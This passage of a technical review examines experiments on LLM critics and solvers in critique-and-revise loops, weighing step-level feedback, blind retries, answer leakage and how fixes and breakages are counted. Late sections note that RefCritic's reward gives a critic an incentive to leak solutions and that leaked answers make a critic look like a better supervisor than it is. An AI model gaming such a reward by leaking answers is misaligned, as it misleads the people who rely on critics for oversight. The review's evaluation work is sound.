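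The difference is unlikely to be chance. In 112 of the 877 pairs, only one of the two retries was right. The correct retry followed the fuller message in 78 of these pairs and the step numbers in 34. If the two messages were equally good, a split at least this uneven would have a probability of 0.00004 under McNemar's test. That test treats the pairs as independent, but many of them concern the same problem, so Wang and colleagues also averaged the differences within each problem. On this measure, the fuller message was ahead by 4.1 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 6.1. It did better on 15 of the 29 problems with flagged traces, did worse on one, and tied on 13.

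### What else the fuller message contained

The experiment shows that this solver did better on these problems when the critique gave more than step numbers. The explanation of the error may not have caused the improvement, because the fuller message also contained other useful information.

The jurors are instructed to say why a claim is wrong and what the correct value or reasoning should be. Some of their descriptions therefore state the correction, and the fuller message often belongs at the correction level. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison cannot separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of a supplied fix.

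The severity labels may also explain some of the reduction in breaks, although the difference is small (18 against 27). In one trace, the solver argued that a matching was unique but considered only swaps of two elements. The conclusion was true, but the argument had a gap, which the jury rated as major rather than fatal. The solver can't tell from a step number alone whether the step has a gap like this or an error that ruins the answer.

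The step numbers were a rather poor guide to where the error was. Jurors also flag steps that build on an earlier mistake, and continued reasoning from a false premise was the most common defect, at 27% of all defects. A flagged trace had about ten flagged steps on average. The solver received them as a flat list that didn't mark the first error, whereas a description usually makes clear where the error began. A message that named only the first error would have been a fairer comparison.

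The instruction to start from scratch also removed the main benefit of a location, which is that the solver can keep its earlier steps. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) suggests how much this may matter, though in a different setting. A language model edited an agent's instructions, in which one rule was causing failures. Given feedback about an unrelated kind of failure, the model repaired 8% of the failures the rule had caused when it rewrote all the instructions, and 65% when its edits were confined to the right module. This result comes from a single model, Qwen, and editing a short set of instructions is much simpler than repairing a proof, but it shows that a location can help a lot when it restricts what the model may change.

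Wang and colleagues counted retries with no readable answer as wrong, and there were 49 of these with step numbers only, compared with 27 with the fuller message. Among the retries that did give an answer, 75.4% were right with step numbers and 78.6% with the fuller message, so the gap shrinks from 5.0 points to 3.2. This is only a rough check, because excluding retries makes the two groups slightly different. But up to half of the 44 additional right answers with the fuller message may have come from the solver reaching an answer more often, perhaps because it used less of its 32,000-token limit working out what was wrong.

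Nobody checked the jury's descriptions against human judgement, and some were presumably wrong. The solver still did better with the fuller message, so the explanations did not all have to be correct for it to help.

Severity can also be used to decide which traces to retry. When Wang and colleagues retried only the 338 traces with a fatal defect, overall accuracy reached 85.3% with the fuller message and 83.5% with step numbers. Retrying only these traces preserved more than half of the fuller message's 8.5-point gain with 39% of the retries.

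### The missing blind retry

Before the retries, 57.6% of the flagged traces had correct answers. After retries with step numbers, 71.2% did. The experiment didn't include retries without feedback, so how much of the rise came from knowing where the errors were is unknown. This omission matters because independent attempts did as well as attempts with feedback in the earlier graph-colouring results.

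Wang and colleagues' data could be used to estimate how often a fresh attempt succeeds, because each flagged trace has 63 other solutions to the same problem by the same solver. The estimate would be the share of those solutions that are right, averaged over the 877 flagged traces. If it were near 71%, the step numbers would have added nothing. If it were near 76%, the diagnosis would only have made up for a disadvantage of retrying with a faulty trace in the prompt. The comparison between the two messages would hold in either case, but the practical conclusion would change, since a developer could get the same accuracy by discarding the flagged solution and sampling again.

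In a fresh attempt, the solver sees neither the critique nor its old draft, so comparing it with a revision doesn't isolate the effect of the critique. That requires a control in which the solver revises its draft without feedback. *DeFAb* (2026), a dataset for testing how models form scientific hypotheses, includes a plan for this control. In both arms, the model writes a proposal and revises it once, with the same evidence, output limits and rule for choosing the final answer. In one arm, it also reads a verifier's account of what the proposal implies. This account omits the set of valid answers, which reduces the risk of answer leakage. The plan also includes counting regressions and tokens used, since two arms with the same number of calls can differ considerably in token use.

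### Fresh attempts and edits

A smaller experiment in *VerifiAgent* (Han, Buntine and Shareghi, 2025) comes closer to a blind retry and covers three levels of feedback. It uses GPT-4o as both solver and critic. The critic first checks whether the solution is complete and consistent, then solves the problem itself with a tool, such as a Python interpreter, a logic solver or a search engine, and compares the results. If it judges the solution wrong, it can report only the verdict, the verdict and a reason, or the verdict, a reason and a suggested method of revision.

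For each kind of message, the solver wrote a new solution with the feedback as a warning in one condition and edited the solution that the critic had rejected in the other. The table shows accuracy on each full dataset, including the solutions that the critic approved and the solver left unchanged. MATH contains competition problems, ProverQA contains logical deductions, and StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions that require several facts.

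| Feedback | MATH: fresh / edit | ProverQA: fresh / edit | StrategyQA: fresh / edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first solution) | 69.4% | 75.3% | 84.3% |
| Verdict | 69.7% / 71.7% | 76.0% / 77.3% | 84.3% / 84.7% |
| Verdict and reason | 74.9% / 72.3% | 77.0% / 74.7% | 85.6% / 84.3% |
| Verdict, reason and method | 73.4% / 72.6% | 77.6% / 74.3% | 86.0% / 83.8% |

Fresh attempts gained at most 0.7 points when the critique said only "Incorrect", which gives a solver almost no information. When the critique also gave the reason for the verdict, fresh attempts gained 5.5 points on MATH, 1.7 on ProverQA and 1.3 on StrategyQA. Adding a suggested method made little further difference and slightly lowered the score on MATH.

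Edits followed a different pattern. On MATH, each extra piece of information helped a little. On the other two datasets, the bare verdict worked best, and each addition lowered accuracy until the edited solutions were worse than the originals. Han and colleagues conclude that models have difficulty correcting an earlier wrong response and do better with a fresh attempt. In their data, this is true only when the feedback includes a reason. With a bare verdict, editing did better than a fresh attempt on all three datasets.

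The critic's accuracy may explain why detail hurt. The critic judged 85% of the MATH solutions correctly, where approving everything would have scored about 69%. It scored 77% on ProverQA and 84% on StrategyQA, where approving everything would have scored 75% and 84%. Many of its rejections on those two datasets were therefore probably mistaken, along with the reasons it gave. A solver that edits a correct solution to satisfy a mistaken reason can make it wrong, while a solver that starts again can still reach the right answer. Han and colleagues did not report how many right answers each message turned wrong, so this explanation remains a guess. Most of the differences outside MATH are also small enough to be chance.

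The gain on MATH has other possible sources. The critic solves the problem with a tool before it writes, so its reason can reveal the answer or a key intermediate value. The gain could also come from more sampling. In a separate test with the same solver and critic, Han and colleagues discarded each rejected solution and drew a new one until the critic approved, up to a fixed limit. This gave 74.0% on MATH, 77.3% on ProverQA and 86.0% on StrategyQA, all within a point of the fresh attempts with a reason. The solver needed 1.3 to 1.6 solutions per question on average, although the critic had to check each new one. On these tasks, the reason seems to have saved the solver a few attempts but not to have helped it solve many problems it would otherwise have missed.

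### Critiques of the answer and critiques of the steps

Chen makes a much stronger claim for detailed feedback. Chen compares step-level critiques with Reflexion-style outcome-level critiques from the same critic, and reports an advantage of 8.5 to 12.1 points for the step-level version. Chen takes this as evidence that what matters is how finely the critique divides up the solution. In the main comparison, GPT-5.4 solves the problems with low reasoning effort and critiques the solutions with high effort. LiveCodeBench is a set of competitive programming problems.

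| Benchmark | Solver alone | Vote over five samples | Outcome-level critique | Step-level critique, best round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (198 questions) | 92.8% | 89.9% | 86.4% | 94.9% |
| AIME 2025 (30 problems) | 26.7% | 88.9% | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| LiveCodeBench V6 | not reported | 41.7% | 37.9% | 50.0% |

The two critics differed in more than granularity. The step-level critic read the whole trace, labelled each step as correct, partly correct or incorrect, and corrected the incorrect ones. The outcome-level critic saw only the final answer, wrote two or three sentences, and was not allowed to mention a step or an equation. The step-level critique's advantage therefore combines the effects of a better-informed critic and of feedback that locates, explains and corrects errors.

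Chen's own example shows how much a correction can contribute. The solver counts cases correctly for four steps, then counts one boundary case twice. The step-level critique marks the first four steps as correct, identifies the double count and includes the instruction to subtract 1, which leaves the solver little reasoning to do. The outcome-level critique recommends a different way of counting, and the solver abandons a sound approach.

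All the figures come from single runs, and Chen chose the best of up to four rounds after seeing the results. The choice of round probably doesn't matter much, since the step-level scores from the second round on stayed between 93.9% and 94.9% on GPQA and between 47.3% and 50.0% on the programming problems. Sample size is a bigger concern, at least for AIME, where a 10-point lead amounts to three problems.

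The AIME baseline is also hard to believe. Suppose the solver gets problem i right with probability p_i. The chance of at least one right answer in five independent samples is then

1 − (1 − p_i)^5

This curve flattens as p_i rises, so for a given average accuracy, the average chance is highest when all the problems are equally hard. At an average accuracy of 26.7%, that maximum is 1 − 0.733^5, or about 79%. A vote can only select an answer that appears among the samples, so its expected score is also at most 79%. In practice it should score well below that, since some problems are much harder than others and a right answer that appears once in five samples will often lose. Yet the reported vote scored 88.9%. Luck on 30 problems could explain part of the excess, but 88.9% of 30 is not a whole number, so at least one of the figures probably comes from a different test.

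The most likely fault is in the 26.7% baseline. If the solver's true score is much higher, most of the reported 63.3-point gain disappears. The step-level loop beats the five-sample vote by 1.1 points, which is less than one problem, and Chen also treats this difference as noise. On GPQA, where the vote scored lower than a single sample, the solver's baseline may again have been measured differently.

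This bears on a second claim, that critiques help in proportion to the critic's lead over the solver. Chen reports a correlation of 0.90 between that lead and the gain. But the critic has no lead in the pair with the largest gain, since the table lists both models at 26.7%. The two GPT-5.4 settings also share one score on GPQA, which suggests that Chen used the same figure for both levels of effort. Across the 11 pairs with complete data in Chen's table, the correlation is about 0.64, and it depends heavily on two pairs in which a solver listed at 11.7% worked with a far stronger critic.

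The results on code raise similar doubts. In all three pairs with a known baseline, the loop scored between 28.8 and 63.5 points below the solver alone. Chen argues that programming errors appear only when the code runs, so a critic that cannot run it can give little useful feedback. That may be right, but it doesn't explain a fall from 78.9% to 15.4%, because a solver that ignored useless critiques would have stayed near its baseline. A difference in how the two figures were obtained, or solutions in a format the tests could not run, would explain it better.

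Step-level feedback still beat outcome-level feedback on three quite different benchmarks. On GPQA the margin was 17 questions out of 198, substantial even for one run. Seeing the trace evidently helps a critic, but Chen's experiment cannot show whether the critic's explanations add anything to its error locations and corrections.

### Removing the reason or the suggested edit

None of these studies separates the reason for an error from the proposed repair while keeping both available. Du, Zuo and colleagues (2026) did so in *CriticGen*, but in a model's training rather than in the messages a solver receives. They trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to read an answer and one grading criterion, then write a score, a reason for the score, a suggested edit, and a rewritten answer, in that order. They also trained versions without some of these fields.

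| What the model learned to write | Answers improved |
|---|---|
| Score, reason, suggested edit and rewrite | 73.5% |
| Without the reason | 60.5% |
| Without the suggested edit | 61.6% |
| Rewrite only | 62.4% |

Du and colleagues conclude that both diagnosis and planning are crucial. Models did better only when they wrote both a reason and a suggestion. Oddly, writing just one was no better than writing neither. This could mean that a reason is useful only when the model turns it into a specific edit, and that an edit is reliable only when it follows from a reason.

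The result could also be a side effect of training. A Qwen2.5-7B model with no training on this task improved 69.5% of answers, more than any of the three reduced versions did. Training on incomplete examples may therefore have made the model worse at rewriting, in which case we can learn little from the table about the information in the missing fields. "Improved" is also a weaker standard than "correct". GPT-5 scored each answer before and after the rewrite on a single criterion, which might concern clarity instead of correctness. GPT-5 also wrote the training examples that the model learned to imitate.

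### Explanations in worked examples

*LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context* (Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations of mistakes made models worse on average, which might appear to contradict the Amazon result. Each prompt contained eight worked examples before the new problem. In one version, each example had a question, a wrong solution, an explanation of the mistake and a right solution. A second version left out the explanation, and a third had only the question and the right solution.

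One example is a problem about the calories in a box of four bags, each with 20 cookies of 20 calories. The wrong solution calculates 400 calories per bag, then divides by four. According to the explanation, the solution should have multiplied by the number of bags. The right solution gives 1,600 calories.

The team tested seven models, including Llama 3 70B and Cohere's Command R+, on four mathematics datasets. The models had to judge whether solutions or single steps were right, edit wrong solutions, or solve new problems. The examples without explanations did better than those with them in 88% of the combinations of model, dataset and task. The average advantage was 2.2 points for editing and 1.9 for solving. Each score is an average over five runs, so the direction of the result is fairly secure for these models, which are now old.

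Prompt length does not explain the benefit of showing mistakes. When Alazraki and colleagues added six more correct solutions to the version without mistakes to make the prompts about equally long, the version with unexplained mistakes still did better in over 80% of cases. The models also seem to have inferred the errors in the examples. Human annotators rated, from 0 to 2, the explanations that the models then wrote for other solutions. The average rating was 1.01 after examples with explanations, 0.98 after examples with unexplained mistakes, and 0.68 after examples with only correct solutions.

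These explanations are about a different problem, so unlike a critique, they cannot identify which step of the current solution is wrong. Even in the editing task, the prompt includes no information about the particular mistake. The solutions to edit came from two smaller Llama models, so the solver is not revising its own work.

The examples also show the right solution directly below the wrong one. A model that can compare "400/4" with a multiplication has little need for an explanation of the difference, and the extra text may lead it to imitate the explanation's style or look for the same kind of mistake where there is none. A solver in a critique loop normally has no right solution to compare with its own, so it cannot infer the explanation this way. The study is more relevant to a developer who wants to use examples to teach a solver how to revise. Pairs of wrong and right solutions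 may be enough for this, and they take less work to produce because nobody has to write the explanations.

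## Critics judged by the revisions they produce

A developer choosing a critic has to compare both the steps each critic flags and what it writes about them. Most benchmarks rank critics by how often they agree with human error labels. Agreement is easy to measure, but a critic can correctly reject a solution and still leave the solver unable to repair it. Some researchers therefore give the critique to the solver and check the revised answer.

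### How well models find errors

In 2023, Tyen and colleagues tested models on BIG-Bench Mistake, which uses fairly simple tasks such as sorting words. GPT-4 had the best score, 52.9%. Hard2Verify, a much harder test, contains 200 solutions to advanced competition problems, with human labels on every step. The average solution has about nine steps, of which about four are wrong.

Wang and colleagues tested single models on Hard2Verify before they built their jury. They report balanced F1, which combines recall R, the share of faulty steps that the critic flags, with specificity S, the share of correct steps that it leaves alone:

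balanced F1 = 2RS/(R + S)

A critic that flags every step has a recall of 100% but a specificity of zero, so it scores zero.

GPT-5.4 scored 83.9 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, scored between 69 and 72. When Opus flagged a step, it was right 82% of the time, but it found only 62.5% of the faulty steps. Given that detection rate, its score implies a specificity of about 90%, so its main weakness is missing errors.

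Pooling weaker judges can catch many errors that a single judge misses. Suppose each of three judges flags 60% of the faulty steps and 10% of the correct ones, and their mistakes are independent. A system that accepts a flag from any judge catches 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%, of the faulty steps, but also flags 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, of the correct ones. Its balanced F1 is 82, compared with 72 for a single judge.

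Real judges share blind spots, especially if they are copies of one model, though discussion can remove some false flags. Wang and colleagues found that a single copy of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, scored below Opus, Sonnet and Gemini, but a jury of three copies beat them by up to 12 points. The jury cost 8% to 16% as much as Opus, depending on how it reached a consensus. Across their juries, the gain from pooling came mostly from higher recall.

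Finding an error can be hard for a model even when it has the right answer. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, asked six models to find the first wrong step in incorrect student solutions. The models saw the solution alone, with a reference solution, or with a corrected version of the student's work. Each model wrote the corrected version itself, using the reference but keeping the student's method. The table shows how often four of the models named the exact step.

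| Model | School problems: alone / reference / corrected version | Harder problems: alone / reference / corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.5% / 63.6% / 64.6% | 39.3% / 43.7% / 49.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 49.9% / 62.4% / 64.8% | 24.1% / 39.5% / 47.9% |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 54.9% / 64.1% / 63.7% | 42.5% / 49.7% / 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 45.0% / 30.4% / 19.1% | 21.9% / 28.5% / 21.5% |

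A reference solution often uses a different method from the student's, so the steps do not line up. How closely the two solutions matched was the best predictor of success, and the model's own ability to solve the problem hardly mattered. Qwen2.5-72B-Math solves such problems well, but when it corrected a student's work, it often left the first error in place and wrote false later steps that led to the reference answer.

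These scores are not comparable with those on Hard2Verify, because the models are older and Srivatsa and colleagues used only wrong solutions and required models to identify the exact first error. Their result still matters for experiments that give the critic an answer key, as Jiang and colleagues did in *Feedback Friction*, because a critic that has the correct answer may still mark the wrong step as the error.

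### Right verdicts with poor explanations

In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) examined how well a correct verdict indicates a critique's quality. They asked people to rate critiques from CriticBench, a benchmark that counts a critique as good if it correctly calls the solution right or wrong.

| Human rating | Verdict right | Verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High quality | 55.3% | 14.6% |
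| Low quality | 26.0% | 4.1% |

Nearly a third of the critiques with a correct verdict were poor. The verdict was correct in 86% of the poor critiques and 79% of the good ones, so in this sample a correct verdict was not a useful sign of quality.

In *RefCritic*, a separate project, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in the revisions. They trained a critic to imitate about 10,000 critiques with correct verdicts, then let a solver use its critiques to revise answers to AIME 2025. With Qwen2.5-14B as both solver and critic, training raised the critic's verdict accuracy from 51.8% to 80.6%, but raised the solver's accuracy after revision only from 14.5% to 15.0%. The solver's first drafts were 14.4% accurate. With a 14B reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, verdict accuracy rose from 71.5% to 78.9%, but accuracy after revision fell from 52.1% to 51.4%.

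Verdict accuracy may be a particularly poor measure here. If the test contained the first solver's natural mix of answers, a critic that rejected everything would have been right about 86% of the time. The team also read the critiques and found that many reached the right verdict through faulty reasoning and offered only vague advice.

A correction-based test keeps the solver and the problems fixed, swaps the critic, and counts how many wrong solutions the revision corrects and how many correct ones it makes wrong. As shares of all solutions, these counts are the terms (1 − A)·d·g and A·f·b in the accounting identity. A new critic can change d, g, f and b all at once, so the test measures the critic as a whole and doesn't show whether its flags or its explanations made the difference.

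### Critics that write the correction themselves

RealCritic, a benchmark by Tang, Li and colleagues, comes close to this design. The critic reads a question and a solution, writes a critique, and then writes a corrected solution. Its score is the share of corrected solutions with the right answer. The team calls this a closed loop because the score depends on the correction that follows the critique. But the critic also writes the revision, so changing the critic changes the solver too.

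The benchmark has 2,093 solutions to problems from eight datasets, five in mathematics and three with multiple-choice questions, mostly in science. About half of the solutions are right. The team took wrong solutions from the strongest available model because their more detailed reasoning gives a critic more to analyse. They took right solutions from the weakest model because the working is often unclear or flawed, which makes these solutions harder to judge. In a separate test, each model critiqued its own answers. The table shows accuracy averaged over the eight datasets.

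| Model | Direct answer | After self-critique | After critique of other models' solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.0% | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| Mistral Large | 58.9% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 67.6% | 62.5% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0% | 61.0% | 57.2% |
| GPT-4o | 58.6% | 54.1% | 55.1% |
| o1-mini | 59.3% | 62.6% | 65.6% |

A critic that approved every solution from other models would score about 50%. All six models scored higher, so they improved on the solutions they received. But four of them did at least slightly better when they ignored the given solution and answered the question directly, so much of the improvement could come from the critic's own ability to solve the problem. The team tuned the prompt and checked the outputs to discourage critics from just writing a new solution, but a critic can still rely on the answer it would have given.

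Only o1-mini, an early reasoning model, gained from critiquing its own work, and its largest gains came on two datasets where its direct answers had scored far below those of every other model. It scored 68.1% on ARC, a science test on which the others scored at least 86%, and 20.1% on College Math, where the others scored at least 40%. Scores that low suggest a problem with the format of its answers, which a second pass might have fixed without improving the reasoning. On the remaining datasets, its score fell by an average of 2.9 points.

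### DeepCritic: learning to find the first error

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DeepCritic*, kept the solver fixed. Their critic started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model whose critiques tended to repeat a step's calculation and approve it. They trained it in two stages, beginning with imitation. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, wrote the examples from solutions with human step labels:

1. The larger model critiques each step separately, up to the first error.
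2. It critiques the step again, either by a different method or by looking for flaws in its first critique.
3. The team keeps the solution only if the second round of judgements matches the human labels on every step.
4. The larger model merges the two critiques of each step into one.

This produced about 4,500 long critiques. In the examples the team kept, the second look had reversed a mistaken judgement on 14% of the faulty steps and 3% of the correct ones.

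The critic then went through reinforcement learning, where it received a reward of 1 if it correctly identified the first error or correctly reported that there was none, and 0 otherwise. One version trained on 40,700 solutions with human labels, and another on 14,200 solutions labeled automatically using repeated continuations from each step, as in GenPRM's training. A step counted as the first error if every continuation from it and from all later steps failed, and more than half of the continuations from each earlier step succeeded.

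Yang and colleagues measured error-finding with a slightly different F1 score, the harmonic mean of the critic's accuracy on wrong solutions and its accuracy on correct ones. For a wrong solution, the critic had to identify the exact first error. The average score across their tests rose from 34.1 to 54.1 after imitation, then to 63.5 with automatic labels or 67.1 with human ones. GPT-4o scored 58.2.

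This training includes no check on whether the critic's reasons are true, and the paper's opening example contains a false reason. The problem is to find the smallest perfect square that is the sum of four consecutive positive even integers, x to x + 6. The solution sets 4x + 12 = y² and includes the claim that y − 2 and y + 2 must both be divisible by 4. Yang and colleagues present this claim as the error, and their critic also rejects it, giving the false reason that y only has to be even.

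But the claim is true. If y = 2k, then x = k² − 3. Since x is even, k must be odd, so 2(k − 1) and 2(k + 1) are both multiples of 4. The critic did not use the fact that x is even. A solver that followed its advice could take k = 2 and answer 16, the sum of 1, 3, 5 and 7, instead of the correct answer, 36.

The critiques nevertheless helped on average. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, solvers of two sizes revised the solutions that each critic rejected. Yang and colleagues report percentages, which convert to these counts:

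| Critic | 7B solver: fixed / broken / accuracy | 72B solver: fixed / broken / accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – / – / 74.0% | – / – / 77.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 4 / 13 / 72.2% | 8 / 12 / 76.2% |
| DeepCritic, 7B | 23 / 7 / 77.2% | 35 / 10 / 82.0% |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 7B (leaks answers) | 36 / 6 / 80.0% | 37 / 5 / 83.4% |

With the untrained critic, the 7B solver fixed 3.1% of its wrong solutions and broke 3.5% of its right ones. At those rates, revision raises accuracy only if the solver starts below about 47%. This fits the results on 60 AIME problems, where the same solver started with four right answers and had five after revising with the untrained critic. With DeepCritic as the critic, it had seven.

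With DeepCritic's critiques, the 72B solver fixed 30% of its wrong solutions and broke 2.6% of its right ones. If those rates stayed the same, critique and revision would raise the solver's accuracy if it started below about 92% and lower it if it started above that.

### Can a weaker critic help a stronger solver?

The 72B solver gained 5.0 points from the 7B critic, more than the 7B solver did. Yang and colleagues see potential here for weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model oversees a stronger one. The result also counts against Chen's claim that the gain depends on how much stronger the critic is than the solver.

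The critic is "weaker" mainly in size, though. DeepCritic, which learned from Qwen2.5-72B's critiques and from human labels, found errors better than that model did, with an F1 of 67.1 against 54.6. The experiment suggests that a small specialist can help a large general model, but it doesn't show that a critic can supervise a solver that is better at finding errors than the critic is.

The size of the gain is also uncertain. Yang and colleagues used a prompt that made solvers write in separate steps, and they note that scores may differ from the models' usual ones. In the RealCritic tests, Qwen2.5-72B directly answered 82.5% of a sample of MATH problems correctly, even though the sample left out the easiest ones. Its rise from 77.0% to 82.0% after revision in Yang and colleagues' study may therefore partly recover accuracy lost to the step format. A blind retry would have shown how much,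 but their study did not include one.

Answer leakage can make a critic that solves problems well look like a good supervisor. The R1-distilled critic often ignored the instruction to stop at the first error, continued to the end of the problem, and gave the right answer. Yang and colleagues therefore list its results separately. It would have ranked above DeepCritic on accuracy alone.

Suppose a critic can solve 40% of the problems that the solver got wrong and states its answer in half of its critiques. A solver that copies those answers would fix 20% of its wrong solutions without repairing any reasoning, slightly more than the 18% that the 7B solver fixed with DeepCritic.

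A developer who only wants right answers may not mind if critiques leak them, but could then let the critic solve the problems and skip the critique and revision. For oversight, the problems that matter are those the critic cannot solve. The most informative measure would therefore be the number of fixes on those problems alone, which Yang and colleagues' figures do not separate from the rest. Removing final answers from critiques is a weaker safeguard, because critiques can still leak intermediate results.

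### RefCritic: a reward for successful revisions

After imitation had failed to produce useful critiques, Tang, Xiang and colleagues made the solver's success part of the critic's reward. The critic writes a long analysis, a verdict and some advice. The solver sees only the advice, along with the problem and its old solution, and writes m new solutions. The critic's reward is

R = R_j + λ·R_r

- R_j is 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 otherwise.
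- R_r is the share of the m new solutions that are right, provided that the old solution was wrong and the critic rejected it. In all other cases it is 0.

With λ = 1, the critic receives a reward of 1 for approving a correct solution, between 1 and 2 for rejecting an incorrect one, and 0 for a wrong verdict.

The formula makes the critic somewhat readier to reject. Let q be the probability that a solution is wrong and g the probability that a revision would then succeed. Rejecting earns q(1 + λg) on average and approving earns 1 − q, so rejecting pays better when

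q > 1/(2 + λg)

For λ = 1 and g = 0.5, the threshold is 40%, compared with 50% under the verdict reward alone. The reward also doesn't depend on revisions of correct solutions, so a false alarm lowers the critic's reward by the same amount whether or not the solver then makes the answer wrong.

Generating revisions during training takes a lot of compute, so the team trained with the verdict reward alone for 600 steps, then added the second reward for another 300, with eight revisions per critique. To isolate the effect of the second reward, they also continued training with the verdict reward alone. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B after one revision. OlympiadBench is a collection of olympiad problems.

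| Training of the critic | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 14.4% | 13.7% | 45.8% |
| Imitation | 15.0% | 15.2% | 46.6% |
| Then verdict reward | 18.5% | 19.1% | 51.4% |
| Then more of the verdict reward | 19.6% | 21.7% | 53.6% |
| Or then both rewards | 21.2% | 23.0% | 55.7% |

The second reward added 1.3 to 2.1 points, the difference between the last two rows. The verdict reward alone produced roughly four-fifths of the total gain. For the R1-distilled solver, adding the second reward changed accuracy by +1.2, −0.7 and −0.1 points, and there was no matching run on the verdict reward. The second reward's benefit for a stronger solver is therefore unproven.

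Rewarding critics for their verdicts improved revisions, although training them to imitate critiques with correct verdicts did not. Longer critiques may explain the difference. During reinforcement learning, the Qwen critic's output grew from about 500 tokens to 3,500, and the R1-distilled critic's from 3,000 to 8,000. A critic that checks more of the working can give the solver more information. But it also uses much more computation, and the solver might have improved by using the same amount itself.

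Both critics also became good at locating errors without training on step labels. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in a solution, the R1-distilled critic scored 77.1, up from 68.8 before training. In this case, at least, learning to judge whole solutions and give useful advice also taught the critic to find errors.

The second reward gives the critic an incentive to reveal the solution, because a critique that states the right answer will probably earn the full bonus. The team screened the imitation examples for leaked solutions, but the reward formula contains no penalty for leaking. The critic had no training outside mathematics, so results in other subjects give some idea of how general its advice is. Revision with the fully trained critics raised accuracy on programming problems by 4.0 points for Qwen and 3.1 for the R1-distilled solver. On GPQA, the gains were about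 half a point.

RefCritic helped models larger than itself only by removing the solutions it rejected and leaving the rest to a majority vote. This is a different kind of evidence, because no solver had to use its advice.

### GenPRM over several rounds

Zhao and colleagues tested GenPRM, their step-scoring model that writes an analysis and runs code, as a critic for Google's Gemma 3 12B. On problems from AMC 2023, a school mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 66.9% to 74.0% after one revision, 76.2% after two and 76.9% after three. The first revision produced a net gain equal to 21% of the answers that were wrong before it, compared with 8% for the second and 3% for the third. Jiang and colleagues saw gains slow similarly with near-complete feedback.

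The 2025 version of the paper compares revisions only with the solver's first draft. It does not test a rival critic, self-critique or a blind retry, and it does not report separately how many answers the revisions fixed and how many they broke. The experiment shows that a model trained to score steps can also serve in a revision loop, but not that the model's written analysis caused the improvement. GenPRM's code can also compute the value the solver needed, so the critique could leak that value to the solver here too.

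### When a right solution gets a bad critique

All these critics sometimes reject correct solutions, and solvers sometimes accept the mistaken criticism. In the RealCritic tests where models corrected other models' solutions, they turned 15% to 30% of all solutions from right to wrong on GPQA and on science and mathematics questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. Only half of the solutions were correct to begin with, so the models broke 30% to 60% of the correct ones. Most of the models would have done better on these datasets by approving every solution.

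This is far more than in Wang and colleagues' retry experiment, where the solver changed 3.6% to 5.3% of flagged correct answers to wrong ones. The designs differ in who rewrites the solution. In RealCritic, the model that made the mistaken objection also writes the new solution, so no other model can reject the objection. In the retry experiment, a separate solver worked the problem again and could reach its original answer despite the critique.

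In Yang and colleagues' tests, a larger solver was not clearly better at resisting bad critiques. With the untrained critic, the 7B solver changed 13 correct solutions to incorrect ones, and the 72B solver changed 12. With DeepCritic, the counts were 7 and 10. These numbers are small and reflect both how often the critic raised a false alarm and how often the solver accepted it. Measuring resistance directly would require giving both solvers the same false critiques of solutions that both had got right.

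### Self-critique without outside feedback

In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that models often did worse after reviewing their own reasoning, but this no longer holds as a general rule. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), five models answered questions, reviewed their answers without outside information, and answered again. Accuracy rose in most cases, but how often the models corrected wrong answers or replaced right ones with wrong ones varied greatly with the task.

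The first task in the table is SAT, in which the model must find values that make a logical formula true. These values are hard to find but easy to check. BBEH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and the table includes only those with open answers. HLE, or Humanity's Last Exam, tests expert knowledge, and the table includes only its multiple-choice questions. Each cell gives the share of wrong answers that the review corrected and the share of right answers that it made wrong, calculated from Stav and colleagues' figures.

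| Model | SAT: fixed / broken | BBEH: fixed / broken | HLE: fixed / broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50% / 6% | 15% / 24% | 10% / 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73% / 0% | 14% / 24% | 12% / 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% / 1% | 22% / 7% | 17% / 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 57% / 1% | 24% / 25% | 19% / 52% |
| Gemini Pro | 100% / 0% | 9% / 0% | 16% / 27% |

On SAT, self-critique works almost as well as an exact checker because the model can substitute its values into the formula and check whether they satisfy it. This supports Saunders and colleagues' argument that recognising an error can be easier than avoiding one. Within BBEH, the gain was also larger on subtasks whose answers were easier to verify (rank correlation 0.65), though this figure is only a rough guide because two language models rated the ease of verification.

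The HLE results are much weaker evidence of self-correction. Four of the five models changed more than half of their right answers to wrong ones, yet their accuracy still rose by 2.5 to 7 points because they started with so few right answers, between 9.5% and 16.5%. Guessing scores 20% on questions with five options, so even random changes could have improved their results. When the models reviewed their answers, they may have made new guesses more often than they found mistakes.

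Stav and colleagues did not include a condition in which the model simply answered again, so some of the gain on each task may come from the extra attempt. Over-revision is also a risk. In Codenames, a word game in which one player gives clues to another, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its first clue in about 99% of turns and scored lower as a result.

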